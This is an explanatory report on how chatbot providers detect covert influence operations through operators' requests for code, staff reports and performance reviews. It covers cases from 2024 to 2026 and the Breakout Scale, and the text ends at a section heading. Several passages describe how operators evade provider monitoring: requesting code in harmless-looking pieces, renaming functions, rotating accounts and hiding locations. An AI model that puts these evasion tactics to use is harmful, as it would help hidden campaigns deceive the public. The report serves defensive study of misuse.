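# Operational requests to chatbots as a sign of influence operations

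## What operators ask chatbots to do, and what the provider sees

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political activists and marketing firms with paying clients all run them. The people who do the daily work, called operators, have started using chatbots much as other office workers have. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published in May 2024 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes operators who asked for short comments, longer articles, and made-up names and biographies for social media. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, are both providers, meaning companies that run AI models and can examine how people use their accounts. Both look for influence operations among their users and publish some of what they find.

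The search is hard because a political comment looks the same whether a citizen or a paid operator asked for it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that asked for short English comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. An American with a high bill could have made the same request. Requests like this, for text or images meant for the audience, are content requests, and they seldom show intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for prompts that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as requests to translate a text or build a website. OpenAI responds by looking at patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges.

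Checking the comment for accuracy would not help much either, because an influence operation need not lie about its subject. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations as efforts to influence public debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity, and reserves "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of falsehoods. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) likewise focuses on actors who conceal their identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which actors "typically" conceal their origin, sponsorship or coordination, and this allows Anthropic to count people producing copy for Russian state broadcasters. Under all three definitions, an accurate comment can be part of an operation if the citizen who seems to have written it does not exist.

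### Operational requests

Running a campaign takes office work, and operators bring that to the chatbot too. An operational request is a request for help with running the campaign. Four kinds turn up in the published cases (the examples are fictional):

- Internal reports for a superior or a client: "Turn these notes into a monthly summary: 40 accounts active, 1,200 comments posted, two accounts lost."
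- Posting code: "My script logs in to the first account and then stops. Where is the bug?"
- Engagement strategy: "Give me a six-week plan to win followers among young mothers in this province."
- Decisions about which account acts: "Here are our twelve personas and a senator's new post. Which three should reply?" (A persona is an invented identity behind which an operator posts.)

The script and the six-week plan would not stand out, since any shop that advertises online might want both. The monthly summary is more suspicious, though an agency that manages accounts for forty restaurants could have written it. The list of personas is a self-revealing request, meaning an operational request whose wording or attachments show that a covert campaign exists or who runs it.

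Real requests cover the same range. One network that OpenAI banned in 2025 asked how to start a TikTok challenge, a question that thousands of honest users might ask. According to OpenAI, users in 2026 uploaded a report to ChatGPT that set out how to build social media accounts that would evade the platforms' detection systems. Some requests are harder to place. Another user in the same investigation wanted ordinary propaganda comments, but called the accounts that would post them a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

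Office work reveals more than propaganda does because an operator has to give the chatbot details of the campaign to get a useful progress report, while a comment can be written without saying who will post it. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts in that case used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to generate fake material.

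### The provider's view and the platform's

A provider can read the prompts, the model's replies and any uploaded files. It also holds account data, such as the email address or phone number used to register, the network a user logs in from and the times they are active. Investigators use this account data to link accounts to one another and to activity elsewhere. In one case of suspected hacking, OpenAI found an email address that someone had used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. In another, it found a cluster of Korean-language accounts that were active in narrow time windows, each working on a separate task.

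Operators can disguise much of their account data. OpenAI does not offer its models in China or Russia, and users there connect through virtual private networks, which hide their location. Operators have more trouble disguising what they type if they want useful help. Anthropic describes Iranian users who registered with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation.

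A social media platform such as X or Facebook has the finished post, the account's creation date, its followers, and the pattern of accounts that repeat one another, but not the instructions behind the post. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places AI companies between upstream email and internet companies, whose services an operator needs first, and downstream platforms, which distribute the finished product. OpenAI most often saw operators use its models when they already had email addresses and social media accounts but had not yet published.

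That position is why a provider may see a campaign before the public does. Anthropic says that planning, choosing targets and drafting all produce signals that its systems can detect, and that it can often stop an operation before it gets going. But a provider can still fail to notice conversations on its own servers. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) describes an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to refine articles and pitch them to editors. When OpenAI announced the bans in October 2026, it counted nearly 100 published articles, the earliest from July 2025.

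Once an operator copies text out of the chat window, the provider has no record of where it goes. Anthropic says that it loses visibility when an operation goes live, and that it then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. Sometimes the provider can't tell whether the text was used. In KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI reports that one operation used ChatGPT to work on correspondence addressed to a US senator, and that it could not confirm whether anyone had sent it.

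Even before publication, the provider may see only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. If operators write the comments with one company's model and the staff reports with another's, neither company sees both.

### From lead to ban

The lead that first makes investigators look at an account may come from the provider's own detection systems or from outside. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035, and the report prompted OpenAI to look for the operation among its own users. Anthropic began one of its 2026 cases after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

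Investigators then look for related accounts, since operators work in teams and some change accounts to get around limits. One man in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts, by Anthropic's count. Signs of a link include shared infrastructure and instructions that recur across accounts.

They then search the open internet for text that the model produced. A word-for-word match ties a private conversation to a public post, which is one form of corroboration, meaning evidence from outside the conversation that supports what the operator wrote. In the Storm-2035 case, OpenAI started from websites that Microsoft had named and used this search to find accounts on X and Instagram. An exact match may cover only a small part of what an operation publishes. Anthropic found one post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that was identical to Claude's text, but it could not say what share of the outlets'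 total output had passed through Claude. Editing a text before posting it makes the match harder to find.

Attribution means judging who runs or commissions the operation. These may be different parties. Investigators weigh the language of the prompts, professional jargon, letterheads on uploaded documents and public records about named individuals. Their conclusions vary in how specific they are. OpenAI judged that one of its two Chinese clusters in June 2026 was probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments. In the other, it found vocabulary typical of China's public security system but could not identify the institution. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had paid for them.

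The provider bans the accounts, usually before it publishes anything. A ban removes the campaign's access to the chatbot but not its social media accounts, so the effect on the campaign varies. After OpenAI banned one network in June 2024, the social media accounts that OpenAI knew of stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Another network kept posting on X after losing access to ChatGPT in 2025, and the Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of it.

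For that reason, the last step, sharing what they know with other companies, matters more than it may appear to. After OpenAI passed on its findings about Storm-2035, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a link nobody had made publicly. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt gives a later example in which Meta reviewed information from OpenAI and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt, who once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks that AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may miss, and wants them to report on it as routinely as social media companies do.

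### Lead, confirmation or explanation

A self-revealing request can enter this process at different points, and its value depends on where.

An operational request can itself be the first lead, when someone pastes in a staff report and so draws attention to an account that nobody suspected. This would be the most valuable use of such requests, but it is the hardest to document. Anthropic credits several discoveries to "internal detections" without saying what they picked up. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that using AI as a shortcut had helped to get the Russian operators caught. His remark would be equally true if the staff reports set off the investigation or if OpenAI found them while already reading the accounts.

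The request can also confirm a suspicion. In 2025 KIOS reported on a Chinese operation that had used ChatGPT for a performance review, which described in detail how the staff had set up and run the campaign. OpenAI compared the review with the network's behaviour on social media and found that the two closely matched. This match makes the review credible, which in turn makes it very hard to read the posts as the work of unconnected people.

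Operational requests can also explain a campaign that investigators have already identified. Posts show what an operation did, but rarely what its staff wanted to achieve or which risks worried them. The work reports in OpenAI's June 2026 investigation cover backup accounts, advertising, and ways to keep a platform from noticing that the accounts are linked. Such reports need checking, because the staff who write them want to impress someone. CNA relays OpenAI's finding that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to help identify incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

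### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale to assess how far an operation really spread, rather than relying on claims of success. Ben Nimmo published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020, when he was head of investigations at the analytics company Graphika. He later became an investigator at OpenAI.

Nimmo starts from two things that can be observed. The insertion point is the community where operators first plant their message. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry the message into a new community. The six categories are based on where the breakouts occur.

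| Category | Condition | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | A pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on several | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
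| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | An Iranian fake story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the operation calls for violence | The 2016 hack and leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

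A rating describes an operation at one moment, so it can rise and later fall. The rating also reflects potential impact. Nimmo gives a Six to the Russian operators who organised two opposing rallies in Houston in 2016 and advised people to bring guns, although fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came and nobody was hurt. He defends the rating by arguing that anyone who had spotted the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

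The ratings depend on judgement and on what investigators know at the time. OpenAI first rated one Russian operation a Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have partnered with it. OpenAI lowered the rating to Two after later research, some of it by the French agency VIGINUM, indicated that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites without the owners' knowledge. Anthropic rated its Bangladeshi case a Three but reported no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. That looks closer to a Two by Nimmo's wording, unless the channels belonged to people outside the operation. Most published ratings are in the lower half of the scale. OpenAI gave its first Five in October 2026, to the Russian campaign in Latin America, after politicians in several countries had commented publicly on the campaign's material.

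Some operations do not want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but misses those that work through personal relationships or by becoming part of a community, and it proposes a framework that also counts such contacts. Low scores from a provider are also ambiguous, because an operation that the company bans while it is still being built will rate a One or a Two however dangerous it might have become.

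## Posting scripts: Bad Grammar in 2024 and a Bangladeshi fake-news pipeline in 2026

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) contains the company's first published cases of influence operations that had asked a chatbot for help with code. It covers five operations that OpenAI had disrupted in the previous three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by an Israeli firm. All five used OpenAI's models to produce text for an audience. The operators of Bad Grammar, a Russian network, and Spamouflage, a Chinese one, also used the models to debug software. OpenAI lists debugging among "productivity gains", along with translating texts and converting double quotes to single quotes in lists, and says such uses would be "banal" outside deceptive networks.

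### Bad Grammar

OpenAI was the first to report on Bad Grammar, an operation it linked to individuals from Russia and named partly for its faulty English. The operators first asked an OpenAI model to debug code that apparently automated posting on the messaging app Telegram. They then had it write short political comments in Russian and English, each in reply to a particular Telegram post. They seem to have posted these comments from at least a dozen accounts.

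The Russian comments typically accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West. The English ones often used the day's news to argue that the United States should not support Ukraine. The operators gave the model personas from both sides of American politics for the English comments, and sometimes two personas disagreed under the same post. The network concentrated on a few channels. In a sample from February 2024, it tried to write replies to three channels twice as often as to the next ten combined. One of the three posed as a conservative American veteran, but Meta had already traced it to Iran.

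Very few of the comments received a like or a reply, and OpenAI rated the network a One on the Breakout Scale. The operators may have found one person to talk to in private messages, but the texts suggest that the person was a cryptocurrency scammer.

They also posted some of the model's refusals. SC Media quotes a Telegram comment in which the model declines to play the part of "a 57-year-old Jew named Ethan Goldstein". Most likely, software posted the model's answer to Telegram without anyone reading it first. The Iranian operation made a similar mistake on its website, where two tags contained the model's reply. Anyone who saw the Goldstein comment could tell that the persona was fake, even without access to the operators' code.

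OpenAI does not say whether the code or the comments first drew its attention to the network. The code alone would have been weak evidence because Telegram openly supports bots and businesses use them for ordinary announcements. Even after seeing the comments, OpenAI says only that the code was "apparently" meant for automated posting. The debugging request was more useful for explaining how the comments probably got from the chat window to a dozen accounts.

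### Spamouflage

Researchers had already followed Spamouflage since 2019, Meta had attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the FBI had traced some of its activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. Its operators asked for a wider range of technical help, including, according to OpenAI, code for managing databases and websites. They also asked how to apply for developer accounts on social media, and had the model analyse the sentiment of large numbers of posts, most of them in Chinese.

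In 2023 the operators asked for help with code that set the theme, or visual design, of a WordPress website. The site, revealscum.com, published criticism of Chinese people abroad who had spoken against their government, along with personal information about them, and called them traitors. None of its content came from OpenAI's models, so a search for model-written text, the usual way to tie a conversation to something public, would have missed it. The coding request let OpenAI connect the site to the operators and publish a domain that nobody had reported before.

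The request did not lead to a quick ban, and Spamouflage was still using the models in April 2024, when it produced English comments attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia. One account on X posted the first comment and others replied with the rest, so that it looked like a conversation. OpenAI found no real users among them. It also found articles from late 2023 on several blogging sites, accusing Japan of polluting the sea with waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. The operation used many platforms, but nobody outside it spread its material much, so OpenAI rated it a Two. Some posts apparently had no viewers except OpenAI's investigators.

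The operators also used the models for personal tasks. One researched camera lenses, and another completed what appeared to be a test assignment for members of the Chinese Communist Party. The assignment is a better clue to the operators' identity than a WordPress theme is.

### A pipeline run by one person

In the 2024 cases, people asked chatbots for code and for comments separately. By 2026, a lone operator in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, had written a program that sent requests automatically, in a case Anthropic calls GTG-54006. The program prompted a chatbot for fake news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the uprising of July 2024.

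*Fake News for the Awami League, Made with AI for 16 Months* (2026), a Bengali-language article in the Bangladeshi daily Prothom Alo, lists four main claims in the fake news: that the Awami League's rivals were planning Taliban-style rule and infiltrating the security forces; that there were murder plots and hit squads around the interim government and the student leaders; that the student leaders were agents of foreign intelligence services; and that opposing parties had embezzled money and formed secret alliances.

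The production line had four stages:

1. A program named "fake_news_3.py" (the ending marks it as written in the language Python) connected directly to Claude. Each run asked for a fixed batch of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts, which are written instructions for an image generator.
2. Claude could not generate images, so the operator probably took the image prompts to another company's model.
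3. The material went through fixed cloud-storage folders and became audio and video. The intended viewers were rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy, whom written articles would not have reached.
4. A second script uploaded the videos to YouTube in bulk, on a schedule set a month ahead. It ran on a continuous integration service, which software teams normally use to test their code automatically on remote machines. According to Prothom Alo, the service also hid the operator's network address.

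The operator also meant the material for livestreams on Facebook and TikTok. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is what 100 batches would produce. Bangladesh Chronicle's *One person used AI to run pro-Awami League ‘fake news’ in Bangladesh* (2026) gives the period as about 16 months. If Anthropic's minimum is close to the true figure, the program ran about once every five days. That output is modest for an automated system, but it would be a lot for one person to invent, write and illustrate alone.

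The operator spread the work over 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection. Anthropic says it found the activity through internal investigations. It saw no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work, and no evidence of a state's involvement, although some of the stories suited Indian interests. Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic could not identify every channel that carried the output. Anthropic gave only a Two to a Malaysian operation that also used several platforms without reaching a wider public, which is another reason to doubt the Three it gave this one.

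The operator's own words leave little doubt about intent. The stories were to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough "so even village people understand", and one remark reads "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic says this last remark comes from "internal communications", an odd phrase for an operation it attributes to one person, while Bangladesh Chronicle refers to notes recovered during the investigation. The remark would count as a self-revealing request if the operator wrote it in an instruction to Claude or in the program itself, but it may have been in a message to somebody else.

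### What a script discloses

When a user pastes or uploads code for repair, the provider receives the code itself, including its names and comments. If a finished program calls the model instead, the provider normally receives only the text of each request and the account it comes from, not the program's file name. Anthropic does not explain how it learned the name "fake_news_3.py", but the operator may well have asked Claude to write or fix the program.

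A posting script mostly performs ordinary tasks. For example, a fictional script might read a table of twelve accounts and sixty texts, log in to each account, post the texts at set times and record any failures.

In one version, the author named the file "spring_menu". The accounts belong to twelve branches of a bakery and use its name. The posts announce opening hours and a new almond cake, and a comment in the code reads "check prices with Mina first".

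In another version, the file is called "wave_2". The accounts have the names of private individuals, and the table lists an age, a town and a mood for each, such as "retired nurse, Leeds, angry". All sixty texts are complaints about the same minister, and the comment reads "client wants these up before the vote".

The bakery's script and the campaign's script work the same way, and an engineer would suggest the same fix for the login step in either. OpenAI includes requests to modify code in its "gray zone" for this reason. The scripts differ only in the file name, the comments, the account list and the texts, which the computer either ignores or just copies.

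The file name is the weakest of these clues. "Wave_2" could refer to many things, and even "fake_news_3.py" could be a student's program for detecting fake news, a common exercise in machine-learning courses. In the Bangladeshi case the name is damning because the program produced invented stories and the operator knew they were invented. Comments in the code are better evidence, since programmers write them for human readers and often use them to record why they want something done.

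An account list suggests an influence operation when the account holders are invented. Length alone shows little, because agencies manage many accounts for their clients. The provider may not see the list at all, since programmers routinely keep account details in a separate file for security, including in legitimate scripts. Operators who let the model choose which account should reply, as some later did, have to supply the list.

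The strongest evidence comes from comparing the code with the political text. A posting script alone could belong to the bakery, and a request for comments in the voices of several Americans could come from a novelist or a teacher preparing a class debate. But if the same user makes both requests, and the comments then appear on Telegram under a dozen names, the user is unlikely to be a novelist or a teacher. Making that connection requires someone who can read both conversations. Suman Ahmed Sabir, a technology specialist interviewed by Prothom Alo, said that it is often unclear which uses of AI count as misuse, and urged companies to use people as well as AI for monitoring.

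### Why code is both harder and easier to disguise

A user can request a comment without saying who will post it, but a working posting script has to specify the platform, the accounts and what to do with them. If any of these is wrong, the script fails. A user who wants a fault fixed also has to show the chatbot the part of the script that contains it.

Programs also last longer than comments, and their developers keep returning to them. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts but worked on the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. Recurring code can link conversations even if none looks suspicious on its own.

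But the names inside a program are mostly for the benefit of people, so code can often do the same job without its most revealing words. "Fake_news_3.py" would have produced the same stories under the name "homework.py". Prose needs its most revealing words to have any effect on readers. A smear against a politician, for example, is useless if it doesn't mention the politician.

Code is also easier than a political comment to request in harmless-looking pieces, because half a comment is still recognisably political. ChatGPT refused the malware developer's direct requests for malicious content, so the developer asked for components, such as a routine for uploading files through a Telegram bot, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says that such pieces are not inherently malicious. The same would be true if someone building a posting script asked for a login routine one day and a timer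 the next.

Some users ask the chatbot to help disguise what they are doing, which shows the provider that they have something to hide. In another hacking case from 2025, Chinese-language users asked ChatGPT for simple ways to conceal the purpose of their code, including new names for its functions. OpenAI could read that request along with their other prompts.

A new name would not have changed the Bangladeshi program's requests either. It would still have asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, whichever of the 29 accounts it used. A fixed format alone doesn't prove that an influence operation is under way, since an online shop may also request product descriptions in batches, but it can link accounts that are meant to look unrelated. Anthropic lists the output format and the scripts among the operation's identifying marks. It expects the operator to return with new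 accounts and has built detection methods around the operation's behaviour.

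## Performance reviews and work reports: Sneer Review in 2025 and two Chinese campaigns in 2026

In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation it named Sneer Review, run by a network that was probably Chinese. The operators had used ChatGPT both for their propaganda and for a performance review of how they produced it. Disguising the work in such a review would defeat its purpose, because a superior reads it to find out what the staff did, whereas a posting script works just as well after its author has renamed everything in it.

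### Sneer Review

Most of the network's requests were for short comments in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu. OpenAI found many of these comments on TikTok and X, and some on Reddit, Facebook and other websites. The operators typically posted one comment from a main account, often created just for that post, and then replied to it from other accounts. One TikTok video celebrated the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. ChatGPT had written the channel's name, the video's subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot. The operators also generated comments opposing the closure.

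The operators took little care over the accounts' identities. An account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English.

The operation got its name from a campaign against Reversed Front, a Taiwanese video and board game in which players resist the Chinese Communist Party. The operators had ChatGPT write dozens of critical comments in Chinese. They then had it write a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash, although OpenAI describes no backlash other than the operators' own comments. They posted the article on a forum.

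The network also targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised China's investments in Balochistan. Accounts linked to the network posted a video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments the network had generated for the video, while TikTok displayed 199 comments under it. OpenAI concluded that the network had probably produced most of the visible discussion.

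Those numbers make the operation's apparent popularity hard to judge. Two TikTok videos collected 25,000 likes between them, and posts by the main account on X typically had around 10,000 views. Assuming these figures were authentic, OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, but said it would lower the rating if most of the likes and views were fake, like the comments. Even the conditional rating is generous, since likes and views are not breakouts in Nimmo's sense. The operation had barely begun on Facebook, where it had two pages posing as news outlets, neither with any followers.

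### What the performance review added

OpenAI says it detected the accounts because they were generating posts in bulk, in a way that fitted a covert influence operation. It saw them drafting performance reviews later, during the investigation. NPR's story about the case, which GBH also carried, mentions the reviews in its first sentence, so readers could easily think the reviews had exposed the network, but OpenAI's account does not support that.

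Bulk requests can draw attention where a single request would not. An honest citizen might ask for one angry comment about a video, but would have little use for 220 in two languages. Still, it is hard to tell from volume alone who is behind the comments or how they organise the work.

The review partly explained how the staff produced the comments that OpenAI had already seen. It covered timelines, the platforms that the staff targeted and the routine care of accounts, down to an instruction to log in to each one and check its activity. OpenAI compared this procedure with the network's public behaviour and found that the two "closely mirrored" each other.

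A match between the performance review and the network's public activity is stronger evidence that the review was genuine if OpenAI identified the accounts without relying on the review. It could have done so by recognising comments that ChatGPT had written for them. In that case, an invented review would have been unlikely to match what the accounts were doing. But OpenAI does not list the features that matched. An outsider can see which platforms an operation uses and when it posts, but not whether a member of staff logged in to every account as instructed, so some of the review may have remained unconfirmed.

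OpenAI made a more specific check in a case from the same report. A network that it linked to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to write comments praising President Marcos and sales pitches for the campaign itself. In the pitches, the network claimed to have created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI looked for the five channels and found them. The company could have exaggerated the number, so finding all five corroborates the claim, although it confirms only that the channels existed, not that they persuaded anyone.

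In the Sneer Review case, a user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI says it has no independent evidence to verify this, and the claim can't be checked against the network's posts the way an account of how the network posted can. The claim may be true, or the user may have stated a role to get text in the right official style, as many users do.

The network's other documents make it harder to tell who its users worked for. One was an essay, modelled on official public security documents, about how public security workers should discipline themselves and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. The Propaganda Department belongs to the Communist Party, whereas public security is police work. Different users may have had different employers, or a contractor may have written for both. OpenAI said only that the operation was likely of Chinese origin.

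### Data Center Bandwagon

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI published findings on two more clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. It called the first Data Center Bandwagon because its operators tried to join the American argument over data centres and electricity bills.

The operators wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese and posted the results from accounts that posed as Americans. OpenAI describes a request for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power companies to guarantee supply for a future period. The operators based the request on a genuine report in a regional newspaper and posted the comics on X with links to real news stories.

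Many Americans were making the same complaint. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes Nimmo as saying that "the debate existed already" and that the operation was trying to interfere in it. By early August, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey cited in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

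The operators' second audience was Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT to insult the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, and asked for messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to speak about the failures of American policy. OpenAI thought this tactic was new.

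Some of their requests were for ordinary office work and could have come from a marketing agency. They used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, and asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

The operators had ChatGPT write, polish and edit work reports that set out their aims. They wanted to establish credible accounts that would last, attract a larger audience in target regions with appealing content, and keep the accounts going by anticipating how platforms would enforce their rules. One report dealt only with Facebook. The operators behind it wanted personas with believable daily lives, whose posts about lifestyle and current affairs would build trust. The personas would then interact with one another so that support for a message looked spontaneous. The operators had also studied Facebook's recommendation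 and reporting systems to reach more people and reduce the risk of losing accounts.

Honest agencies also want a large audience and accounts that last, but they seldom need to invent the people behind the accounts, and they have no reason to worry that a platform will notice the accounts work together. The Facebook report reveals an influence operation because it combines all four concerns.

These documents also helped with attribution. In *Inside OpenAI's Investigation into Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Debates*, a talk that OpenAI (2026) posted online, an investigator said there were signs of a link to a private Chinese technology company. The reports the operators were editing suggested that this company probably worked for provincial government bodies. Other clues included prompts in Chinese and activity during Beijing business hours, when most Americans are asleep.

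OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China" and that their operators were "likely part of" a social media team at the private company, which it did not name. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT*, OpenAI did not directly attribute either campaign to the Chinese government. A company with government clients may also do work that no government ordered, and OpenAI published no document in which a client asked for comments about data centres.

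OpenAI did not say in its report what first drew attention to the accounts. According to E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, OpenAI said it caught the campaign because the operators were using ChatGPT to create content for social media. If that description is exact, content requests first drew attention to the accounts, as they had in Sneer Review. It may also be a loose way of saying that the operators used ChatGPT.

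### An outside check

Part of this case could be checked without OpenAI's data. In August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese network, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, looked for them by taking an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's published screenshots and searching for it in a Clemson archive of suspended accounts, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

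The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, and he recognised some posts in X's screenshots from OpenAI's June report. He had no doubt that the two disclosures were connected.

The work reports clearly show that the operators hoped to keep their accounts alive. They failed to do so on X, where the accounts survived for only two or three posts. However, their most detailed plan was for Facebook, and they may not have followed it on X.

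Linvill's search also matters because the companies that exposed the campaign have money at stake. OpenAI and the businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X, need data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. The Clemson archive confirms that the posts existed and that hardly anyone saw them, but it can't be used to check what the operators wrote in their work reports, which OpenAI describes without reproducing.

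### Tech and Tariffs

The second cluster in OpenAI's June 2026 report generated short comments and political cartoons that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to depict President Trump in the cartoons and to leave out China and Xi Jinping. They asked for text in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

This cluster included the user who called its accounts a "water army" and told ChatGPT to produce content that would benefit China. The user wanted comments, so this was a content request, but the phrase revealed as much as some staff reports do. It showed that several accounts acted together and that the user helped run them. The user did not need to disclose this, because ChatGPT could have written the comments without it.

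The operators also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, but OpenAI published nothing about the reports' contents and based its attribution on other requests. The operators asked for assessments of how the public might react to protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, traffic enforcement and petitioning (the Chinese practice of taking complaints to higher authorities). They also asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

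OpenAI concluded from this public security vocabulary only that the accounts were likely supporting activities in line with the Communist Party's interests. A police officer and a contractor writing for the police would use much the same words.

Chat records covered only part of this campaign. Another group of X accounts claimed that ChatGPT had compromised their personal data, which OpenAI calls entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to connect them to the campaign through their public behaviour. They repeatedly amplified the campaign's accounts, and once accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of the same network.

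OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) puts that operation in Category One. The companion page, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), gives no rating, and the full report doesn't rate that campaign either. But CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns "a 1 and 2". If so, Data Center Bandwagon was presumably the Two, which would fit an OpenAI investigator's remark that it was active on both X and Facebook. The difference matters little in practice. Another investigator said that some of the data centre posts had about three views, and suspected that these came from himself, Nimmo and the operator.

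### 2025 and 2026 compared

News reports in June 2025 revealed that OpenAI had read a Chinese network's performance reviews. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) reports that the two campaigns OpenAI exposed a year later were active in late 2025 and early 2026. Their operators were therefore still using ChatGPT for staff paperwork months after the first case became public.

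The Data Center Bandwagon operators had studied what Facebook could detect and had planned for the loss of accounts. They then described these precautions to OpenAI, another American technology company that employs people to look for influence operations. They hid their location from OpenAI, but anyone in mainland China has to do that to use ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of caution.

The operators may have thought of ChatGPT as office software. In the talk, an OpenAI investigator said that operators who adopted AI to avoid language mistakes had not considered that a second team of investigators could then find them. He was speaking about influence operations in general, and he has an interest in making the operators sound careless.

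It is also possible that the operators knew the risk and accepted it. A social media account takes time to build and loses its followers and history if it is suspended, while a chatbot account has no audience to lose. After OpenAI banned the accounts linked to the Philippine marketing company, it believed that the same people tried several times to come back. If a chatbot account is so easy to replace, an operator may reasonably take more care over the accounts on Facebook.

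Neither explanation shows that anyone failed to learn from Sneer Review. To show that, the same people, or at least people who had heard about the case, would have to have carried on as before. OpenAI does not connect either of the 2026 campaigns to Sneer Review, and it could not identify the institution behind Tech and Tariffs. An X account in that campaign had shared images of President Marcos that also appeared in another Chinese operation, which OpenAI had reported in October 2025, but OpenAI considered the overlap insufficient to establish a link. There is also no sign that the contractor's staff had read OpenAI's earlier reports. China has many such teams, including the one behind the "cyber special operations" that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement described in status reports, and a warning to one team may not reach the others.

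The comparison also includes only operators whom OpenAI caught. Someone who read about Sneer Review in 2025 and went back to writing performance reviews without a chatbot would not appear in a 2026 report. The later cases therefore show that the practice continued after the publicity, but not whether it became rarer.

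## Deciding which accounts should reply: Anthropic's influence-for-hire cases

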